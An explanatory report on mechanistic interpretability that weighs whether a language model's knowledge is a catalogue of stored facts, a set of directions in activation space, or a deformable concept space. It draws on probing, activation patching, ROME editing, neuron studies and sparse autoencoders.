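# Is a language model's knowledge a catalogue of facts or a deformable space of concepts?

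## The question and the tools used to study it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues. Given the words "Paris is the capital of", any current model assigns "France" a very high probability, and in that sense it knows which country Paris is the capital of. Researchers disagree about the form this knowledge takes inside the network. It might be one entry among millions in something like a catalogue, which an engineer could rewrite without changing the rest. Or it might consist in where the model places Paris in relation to France, Rome, Lyon and everything else, so that changing it would also shift related concepts. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for the answer inside the network, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods and hypotheses.

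### From text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets non-experts inspect and alter a model's internal states. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and processes these vectors through a stack of layers.

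Every layer has an attention part and an MLP part (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron). Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that a running total builds up at every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After L layers, the total at one position is

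h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

where h(0) is the token's starting vector and a(k) and m(k) are the outputs of attention and MLP in layer k. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Whatever one layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position it forms a "query" vector, takes its dot product with the "key" vectors at that position and every earlier one, and turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. It then mixes the "value" vectors from those positions in those proportions. In "Paris is the capital of", the vector at "of" can take in information from "Paris" and "capital" that narrows down the next word. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the original design, one that sets negative numbers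 to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information and MLP layers as often retrieving facts, though how far the second description holds is part of the dispute.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are then converted into probabilities. At "of", the most probable next token is "France". To write a longer text, the program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again.

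This process uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the entries of all the matrices, including the table of starting vectors. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the vectors that the model computes for each input. The token "Paris" starts from the same vector in "the French city of Paris" and "the Trojan prince Paris", but attention adds different information from the earlier words, so the two activations differ after a few layers. During a run, the model can draw only on its weights and the prompt. If the prompt does not mention France, the link from Paris to France has to come from the weights, and the activations carry it only during that run.

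### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. To look for a city's country in the activations, a researcher would collect the activations at "Paris", "Lyon", "Rome" and "Milan" in thousands of sentences, label each with its country, and fit a linear classifier, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and picks the label with the highest score. If the classifier assigns "Paris" to France in sentences not used for fitting, the country is decodable from the activation.

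Researchers use representational similarity analysis, or RSA, to study the overall arrangement of items in a model rather than their individual properties. The researcher writes down how far apart each pair of items should be under a hypothesis, measures how far apart they are in the model, and correlates the two lists. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) applies this hypothesis-driven form of RSA to language models during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts Paris and Rome at distance 0.3, and France and Italy also at 0.3. Each capital is 0.5 from its own country and 0.8 from the other one. One hypothesis is that the model groups words by country, so it sets the Paris–France and Rome–Italy distances to 0 and the other four to 1. Another hypothesis groups cities with cities and countries with countries. The first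 correlates with the model's distances at 0.11 and the second at 0.80, so this imaginary model groups the words mainly by type of place. Real studies use far more pairs. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) samples 500,000 pairs of words and repeats the calculation at every layer.

Researchers use probes and RSA only to observe a model's activations, but they use steering and patching to change those activations during a run and see how the output changes. To steer, a researcher might average the activations for sentences about Italian cities and subtract the average for French ones to get a vector v. While the model processes "Paris is the capital of", the researcher adds a multiple of v to the residual stream, changing h to h + αv. If the probability of "Italy" rises relative to that of "France" as α grows, that direction has some influence on the answer.

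*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines patching as overwriting some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. For example, a researcher runs the model on "Rome is the capital of" and saves the activation at "Rome" in a chosen layer, then runs it on "Paris is the capital of" with the saved activation in place of the one at "Paris". If the model now answers "Italy", the patched activation was enough, in that context, to carry the difference between the two prompts. If it still answers "France", the relevant information lay at another layer or position, so researchers usually test all of them.

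Knowledge editing changes the weights, so the new answer persists in every later run. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), first adds noise to the prompt's vectors until the model no longer answers "France". It then restores the clean activation of one MLP layer at a time to find the layer that best brings the answer back. Finally, it adds a rank-one matrix, the product of a column and a row, to that MLP's second matrix. The row responds to one input pattern, here the one for Paris, and the column determines what the layer now outputs, here something that leads to "Italy". The edit also partly changes the output for inputs that partly resemble the pattern, but not for inputs at right angles to it. An edit may or may not also change the answers that should follow from it. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these consequences ripple effects and gives the example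 of editing "Paris is the capital of France" and then asking about "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris belongs to France".

### Decodable and used

A probe's success can be misleading, because a flexible probe with enough data can learn the task itself. For example, it can learn to recognise the word "Paris" in the activation and memorise the label that goes with it. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word type a random label, kept that label fixed wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

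On ELMo, a language model of that period, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Judged by accuracy alone, the two would have looked equally informative. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), nonlinear probes for the colour of an object had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82 per cent of the time in all six models tested, but the control probes did as well or better, since there were only about eight colours to guess from. The corresponding probe for country capitals on one Llama model scored 40 per cent, against 13 for its control. Because of that gap, the lower score is better evidence that the activations held relevant information.

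A control task shows at most that the information is really there, not whether the model uses it. An early layer may compute which country a city is in, and the result may remain in the residual stream without any later layer using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the model's main task does not require.

To test for use one has to intervene. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, takes the direction w that a probe has found and removes the part of the activation that lies along it:

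h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

If deleting the French-or-Italian direction makes the model worse at completing "Paris is the capital of", the model was relying on something in that direction. If the model does just as well, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Conversely, patching only the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction tests whether that part is enough to produce the new answer.

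Barez and colleagues warn that intervening with a steering vector can disturb several things at once or produce the expected answer by a route that the undisturbed model never takes. A successful intervention shows that an activation can influence the output, which a probe cannot show, but establishing how the model normally works requires further evidence.

### Three accounts

On the stored-fact account, a model's knowledge is many separate associations stored in its weights, each retrieved by its own cue. For example, "Paris" together with "capital of" retrieves "France", as a key retrieves a record in a database. The internal vector for Paris can be arbitrary, as long as it differs enough from other vectors to serve as a key.

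In the direction account, each concept is a direction in activation space, and each activation is a weighted sum of only a few of these directions. The activation at "Paris" might combine directions for cities, France, and capitals. There can be far more directions than dimensions, provided the directions are nearly at right angles to one another.

On the concept-space account, knowledge lies in the distances, order and regions among concepts. The days of the week form a ring, with Monday beside both Tuesday and Sunday, and the ring contains information that no single day does. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, take this idea from work on conceptual spaces in cognitive science and contrast it with the assumption that steering should follow straight lines. They look for a manifold, a smooth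 curve or surface in activation space on which related activations lie.

### What "deformable" means

In this report, a space of concepts is deformable if moving one concept shifts related concepts in proportion to their closeness. For example, if an edit moves Paris towards Italy, Lyon should move part of the way, Brussels less and Osaka hardly at all. If only Paris moves, the model behaves like a table of separate facts. If the neighbours scatter regardless of how close they were, the space has broken rather than deformed. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) provides a measure of this breakage based on the distances between entities.

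Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation preserves the distances between points while changing nearly all their coordinates, so a test for deformation has to compare distances, rather than raw coordinates, before and after the suspected deformation.

A representation can change in three ways. Editing or further training alters the weights, which affects every later run. Context alters the activations while the weights stay fixed, as with the city and the Trojan prince. Within a single run, the vector for a token changes from layer to layer as attention and MLPs add to it. RSA can measure all three kinds of change because it needs only two sets of distances over the same items. For example, *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019) compares a model with itself under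 different amounts of preceding text. Philosophers would call these changes in the vehicle, the state that does the representing. The content, which is what the state represents, may or may not change too.

### What each account predicts

The accounts come apart most clearly in four tests.

| Test | Stored facts | Directions | Concept space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit "Paris is the capital of" to give "Italy" | That answer changes and related answers stay as they were | Answers change wherever later layers use the altered direction | Answers about close neighbours shift most, and distant ones hardly at all |
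| Infer a relation never seen in training | Fails unless the model chains several lookups | Works if one direction expresses the relation for many pairs | Works from positions alone, though only approximately |
| Redefine "Paris" in the prompt | The prompt supplies a rival answer to one cue | The activation mixes the same fixed directions in different strengths | Related concepts rearrange around the new definition |
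| Steer from Monday to Thursday | One answer gives way to the other, and the days between play no special part | A straight line works, with Monday fading as Thursday grows | A curved path passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, while a straight line leaves the curve and gives odd outputs |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. The contrast in the second row comes from *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), which defines both kinds of memory mathematically. In associative memory, the score for a link between u and v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where the vectors Φ are arbitrary and the matrix W records which pairs occurred together in training. In geometric memory, the score is Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v), so the arrangement of the vectors has to encode the relations itself, including relations between items that never occurred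 together. The direction account predicts much less about editing, because it describes activations and an edit changes weights. It is also consistent with ordered steering in one case, where a quantity such as age runs along a single direction and a straight line therefore passes through the intermediate values in order.

The stored-fact prediction that edits stay local assumes that the keys are nearly at right angles. If the keys for Paris and Lyon overlap, a rank-one change aimed at Paris will also alter what is retrieved for Lyon, even in a plain lookup table. A side effect on a neighbour is therefore weak evidence for a concept space. Side effects that diminish steadily with distance in meaning would be stronger evidence. Someone defending the lookup table could attribute them to overlapping keys, but would then have to accept that the keys are arranged by meaning.

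The three accounts do not always compete. The stored-fact account is mainly about weights and the direction account about activations, while the concept-space account can apply to either. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) combines two of them by treating concepts as directions and facts as learned connections between those directions. An MLP could also look up a fact in a table and output a vector on a ring, and that ring could lie in a plane spanned by two directions. The accounts conflict most when two of them describe the same facts in the same weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues treat the lookup table and the geometric arrangement as rival solutions to one training problem, both of which fit the data.

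## Knowledge as stored facts

A conventional knowledge base stores triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). On the stored-fact account, training writes something similar into a language model's weights.

### Asking a model for facts

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested how well a language model could stand in for such a database. They turned triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ____", and checked whether the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. Their test set, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), covered 41 relations from the database Wikidata, some biographical facts, common-sense statements and 305 reworded quiz questions. The models had no extra training for the task, so their answers had to come from what they had learned by predicting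 words.

The best model tested was BERT-large, a transformer with 340 million parameters that reads the words on both sides of a gap. On the Wikidata facts, it ranked the right word first 32.3 per cent of the time. A conventional program that extracted triples from sentences stating the same facts, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8 per cent. Always guessing the most common object for each relation would have scored 22.0 per cent. BERT did better on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" (74.5 per cent) than on many-to-many ones (24.3 per cent), and it got only 1.4 per cent of birth dates right.

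Petroni and colleagues treat such scores as a lower bound, because a different wording might have drawn out facts that theirs missed. But some of the right answers may have been good guesses. BERT did better when its training text mentioned the object often, but how often the text mentioned the subject made no such difference. If BERT were storing an entry for each subject, one would expect mentions of the subject to matter more. Its mistakes were also usually of the right type. For the birthplace of the Florentine composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, its top five answers were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. A plain table with no entry for Conti would give no reason to prefer Italian cities.

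*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) made the LAMA sentences harder by inserting a negation or putting a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ____". According to *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this literature, BERT's accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements, and the model could guess some answers from superficial clues in the wording. The review also reports that training on explicit facts made models much more robust. These models are tiny by current standards and their scores are outdated, but any test of recall still has to distinguish a stored fact from a plausible guess.

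### MLP layers as key-value memories

If the weights hold associations, the MLP layers are a natural place to look, since they contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noticed that the formula for an MLP is almost the same as the formula for a "neural memory", a component that engineers had designed to store pairs of vectors. Leaving out a constant offset, it is

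MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the input vector at one token position, and f sets negative numbers to zero. Each row kᵢ of the first matrix is a key, and the matching row vᵢ of the second matrix is its value. The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the input fits the key, and the better the fit, the more of the value the layer adds to the residual stream. A key and its value make up one neuron.

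Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer, retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, and those from layer 10 upwards mostly responded to topics.

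Multiplying a value by the matrix that turns the model's last vector into word scores gives a score for each word. For one value in layer 15, "part" had the highest score, and 92 per cent of the 50 texts that most activated its key continued with "part", as in "owing in large part". Even in the upper layers, the value's top word matched the next word of the text that most activated the key in only up to 3.5 per cent of neurons, though that is thousands of times the rate expected by chance. In the lower layers, the two words almost never matched.

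These layers don't look much like a catalogue with an entry for Paris. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it, so the answer came from the neurons' combined output. Where one neuron agreed with the layer's output, the word was often a very common one such as "of", or the input was very short. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may "cache" frequent patterns in single neurons and assemble everything else from many.

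*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returns to this way of reading an MLP. It compares the MLP's key-value memories with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into more readable parts, and finds the memories nearly as interpretable.

The formula alone proves little, however. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a key-value store over its training data. Each training step adds to the matrix W the product of a correction eₜ and that step's input xₜ, so the trained layer computes

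Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜ · x)

where W₀ is the matrix before training. Every past input acts as a key and every past correction as a value. This is true whatever the layer has learned, including a smooth map of concepts. The stored-fact account therefore needs evidence that particular facts have entries of their own, which someone could change one at a time.

### Tracing and rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for that evidence in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Causal tracing, the first stage of ROME, obscures the subject with noise and then restores one clean activation at a time. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", an activation's indirect effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle" above its level in the noisy run.

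Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only an attention output recovered 1.6. When the researchers kept the MLPs at that token corrupted, restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject's name and add stored properties of the subject to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

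The editing method ROME tests this conclusion by changing the second matrix, W, of one such MLP. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that stores many pairs at once, so that multiplying it by a key gives roughly the matching value. (Their key is the pattern of activation across all the neurons in the layer, whereas Geva and colleagues assign one key to each neuron.) The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

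- k is the key for the subject. To get it, the researchers put short random texts in front of the subject's name and average the neurons' activations at its last token.
- v is the new value. A search by gradient descent finds an output vector that makes the model give the new answer while changing as little as possible how it continues a phrase such as "Paris is a".
- C records how the neurons' activations vary together over a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, plays down whatever many keys have in common and so picks out what is distinctive about this subject.
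- v − Wk is the gap between the output wanted and the output the layer gives now. The denominator is a single number that scales the change to the right size.

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject. For any other key x, the result is

W′x = Wx + (v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The last fraction measures the overlap between the two keys. If it were 0.1 for Lyon after an edit to Paris, the layer's output for Lyon would change by a tenth as much as its output for Paris.

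To measure the results, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The same test applies to paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, where the old answer is still correct, that answer must keep the higher probability. Each figure below is the percentage of cases that passed.

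| Model and method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, knowledge-neuron editing | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains one layer on the new statement, also changed the answer but badly damaged the model's answers about neighbouring subjects. ROME lowered the score on those subjects by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in the larger GPT-J. After the edit to Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in the same field as before.

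The editing experiment by Meng and colleagues is the best single piece of evidence for the stored-fact account. One small change to one matrix rewrote a fact across different wordings and left most of the similar facts unchanged. The edits also worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly the location that tracing had identified. The test is lenient, though, since the false answer only has to be more probable than the true one. The edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, as one would expect of a table that stores each fact under its own cue.

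### From the name to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traces recall through the layers by blocking attention between chosen positions and checking when the answer fails. Early MLP layers add many attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. For Paris these might include France, the Seine and the Louvre, whether or not the prompt concerns them. Information about the relation, here "capital of", reaches the last position of the prompt separately. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute that fits the relation, and some of those heads store associations between subjects and attributes in their weights. If this is right, the unit of storage is closer to a whole record about Paris than to a single triple.

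The model has to recognise a name before it can retrieve facts about the person. A team at Google DeepMind studied how early MLPs look up the tokens of an athlete's name and map them to a sport. Michael Jordan's first and last names are both common and neither suggests basketball, so the model has to memorise which sport the combination goes with. Facts like this fit the stored-fact account best because the model can't work them out from a general rule.

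Models seem to differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations more in attention. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a design without attention layers, by treating several of its matrices in turn as the memory. So the account should not assume that only MLPs store facts. Any matrix can hold associations, and training may put them in different places in different designs.

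### Capacity and built-in tables

A catalogue of facts would also have to fit in the model's parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial biographies with randomly chosen details and estimated that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter if it sees each fact often enough. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, included random strings in their training data and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. At two bits per parameter, a model the size of GPT-2 XL could hold three billion bits. A date within a given century takes about 15 bits to specify, so the model could store some 200 million birthdays, not counting the bits needed for the names.

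A model therefore has room for a very large table, but these figures measure how much information it can reproduce, not how that information is stored. The same number of bits could lie in separate entries or in the positions of points in a space. Random data also have no similarities of meaning by which a model could arrange the items, so a model that memorises random birthdays one by one may still represent countries and animals in a quite different way.

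Some designers have built the table into the model. *Entities as Experts* (2020) describes a model with a separate memory for named entities. It correctly identified 61.8 per cent of hidden entities and 56.9 per cent of hidden tokens, compared with 58.6 and 45.0 per cent for a version of almost the same size without this memory. On LAMA, it was much better than BERT at questions whose answers were names or similar expressions, but much worse at the common-sense questions.

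More recent designs use far larger tables. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges et al., 2024) replaced some MLPs with banks of trainable keys and values, where only the few best matches contribute to each token. The resulting models beat ordinary ones that had used more than twice as much computation, with the clearest gains on factual questions. DeepSeek's Engram (2026) uses the last few tokens of the text to look up a stored vector directly. Compared with a model that had the same number of parameters and used the same computation per token, it scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 5.0 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. DeepSeek's explanation is that the early layers no longer have to reconstruct familiar phrases, so more of the network is free for other things.

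These gains are large enough to make it plausible that ordinary transformers use part of their computation to imitate a lookup table. They are weaker evidence about where an ordinary transformer stores its knowledge of Paris, because a network with a special component for a job may do that job quite differently from one without it. The 2020 model's poor common-sense scores also suggest that a table of entities suits some kinds of knowledge much better than others.

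### Disputes about location

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this on individual facts from CounterFact, using several editing methods. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in the layer where tracing shows the largest effect for that fact. But the tracing results were almost useless for choosing which layer to edit, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little effect.

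The residual stream offers a likely explanation. Because it is a running sum, an edit in one layer can add enough evidence for "Italy" to outweigh the evidence for "France" from another layer. The old association would still be in the weights. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, which fits the finding that edits work in many layers. But if a fact can be written almost anywhere in that range, a successful edit shows only that a layer can store the fact, not that it was storing it before the edit.

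A related dispute concerns "knowledge neurons", a term Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022 for neurons that a gradient-based score links to a particular fact. They edited facts by changing the weights of those neurons, but in the CounterFact tests this did little better than no edit. Niu and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They showed that the same methods can find and alter grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun. They argue that MLP weights store patterns of word use, and that calling those patterns knowledge is a mistake.

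Someone defending stored facts can accept much of this. Geva and colleagues had already found keys for word endings as well as topics, and the account does not require that MLPs store only facts. Whether a pattern of word use counts as knowledge is a question about what the stored state represents, and experiments on where it is stored will not settle it. The failure of knowledge-neuron editing is a stronger objection, because it counts against the simplest version of the account, in which each fact is stored in a handful of neurons that an engineer could find and rewrite.

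### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026) re-examined that simplest version in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Many researchers had given up on single neurons because one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. This is usually attributed to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Facts also seemed to be spread across too many neurons to read. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. As they explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream, so researchers can check which words that vector promotes. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other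 layers.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They describe recall as running along several interpretable paths.

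One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of the neuron, based on what activates it, does not mention John. The two facts share this neuron because their answers share a word, though they have almost nothing else in common. Weakening the neuron would therefore reduce its contribution to both answers. Neither a catalogue of fully separate entries nor a space of concepts where closeness means closeness in meaning would predict this. Because the model has other paths to each answer, losing this one neuron might change neither.

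The same paper reports that most of the "unlearning" methods it tested, which train a model to forget hazardous material, appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This fits the suspicion about ROME. An association is easier to suppress or override than to delete, particularly when many neurons carry it.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured how many neurons a language model uses at a time. They studied a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters that routes each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen blocks left 320 of 4,096 in each layer and raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to distinguish text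 that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) ran the same kind of test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

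So many neurons are active on each token that a fact is unlikely to have one, or even a few, to itself. The stored-fact account doesn't require dedicated neurons. The fact about Paris can be a sum over hundreds of shared parts, as long as the sum for Lyon is different enough that an engineer can change one without changing the other.

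## Knowledge as directions in activation space

If the answer "France" comes from hundreds of neurons acting together, single neurons may be the wrong place to look for concepts. Later layers receive only the sum of what the neurons add, a vector in the residual stream, and there are many ways to break a vector into parts. On the direction account, the parts that matter are concepts. It describes the activation h at a token as

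h ≈ a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ

Each c is a vector of length one that stands for a concept, such as being a city or being in France. Its coefficient a is zero if the concept is absent and positive if it is present. Nearly all the coefficients are zero for a given token. The concept vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions.

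In 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic described two parts of the linear representation hypothesis (quoted in Hewitt, 2026, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). "Composition as addition" means that a model represents two concepts together by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that the size of a vector's coefficient represents the concept's strength, or the model's confidence in it. If a text is probably, but not certainly, about Monday, its activation should contain a smaller amount of the Monday vector.

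### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space of d dimensions has room for only d vectors that are all at right angles to each other, and a model surely needs more concepts than that. But if the angles only have to be close to right angles, the number of vectors that fit grows exponentially with d. The residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random vectors of length one in a space that size typically have a dot product of about ±1/64.

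The price is interference. To find out how strongly concept j is present, a later layer takes the dot product of its vector with the activation:

cⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σₖ aₖ (cⱼ · cₖ), where k runs over all the other concepts

When 100 other concepts are present at strength 1 and the directions are random, the second term is typically about 0.16, so the layer can easily distinguish aⱼ = 0 from aⱼ = 1. With 1,000 other concepts, the term is about 0.5 and the reading becomes unreliable. This scheme, called superposition, therefore works only if few concepts are present at a time. Small networks trained on artificial data adopt it when each feature is rare enough.

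A neuron can fire on several unrelated inputs for reasons other than superposition, and the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three. In the simplest, a network has no more concepts than dimensions and represents them as directions exactly at right angles to each other, but those directions don't line up with its neurons, so each neuron responds a little to many concepts.

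Researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover the concept vectors from a model's activations. The first half of such a network computes many coefficients from h, usually far more than h has dimensions, and its second half adds up one learned vector per coefficient:

a = f(Wh + b), ĥ = a₁c₁ + … + aₙcₙ + b′

where f sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts everything except h so as to minimise

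|h − ĥ|² + λ(a₁ + … + aₙ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the activation, and the second penalises using many concepts at once. Researchers do not specify the concepts in advance. After training, they name each vector by reading the texts on which its coefficient is large.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied this method to a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater scored neurons and features out of 14 for how well an explanation fitted them. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12.

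Because of those scores, many researchers began to study features instead of neurons. But the researcher chooses the number of features, and a larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several. An autoencoder will also express any activations as a sparse sum of features, whether or not the network uses those features, so researchers need other evidence that the features are the model's own concepts.

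### From word analogies to a formal hypothesis

The idea is older than transformers. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) showed that taking a network's vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". This method solved almost 40 per cent of a set of grammatical analogies. The difference between "woman" and "man" acted as a direction for gender that also worked for other words, though far from always.

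Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) formally defined the idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A model's score for the next word y after a context x is the dot product λ(x) · γ(y), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's output vector. Xiong (2026) restates the definition in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, where a direction represents a concept if adding any positive multiple of it to λ(x) makes the concept more probable and leaves the probability of every "causally separable" concept unchanged. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary while the other stays fixed. For example, a word's language and the gender of the person it refers to are causally separable, since English and French both have words for "king" and "queen".

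It makes no sense to ask whether two concepts are at right angles until someone has chosen a way of measuring angles. If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, all the scores stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But two concepts that were at right angles may now be at 30 degrees. Unlike a rotation of the residual stream, this change need not preserve distances.

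Park and colleagues choose it by meaning: causally separable concepts must come out at right angles. They show that, under certain assumptions, the following "causal inner product" does this:

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ C⁻¹ γ′

where C records how the output vectors vary together across the vocabulary. With this measure, the vector that a probe should use to read a concept is also the vector that steers the model towards it. In raw coordinates the two can differ. The choice matters for the concept-space account as well, because its distances depend on it just as much as the angles do.

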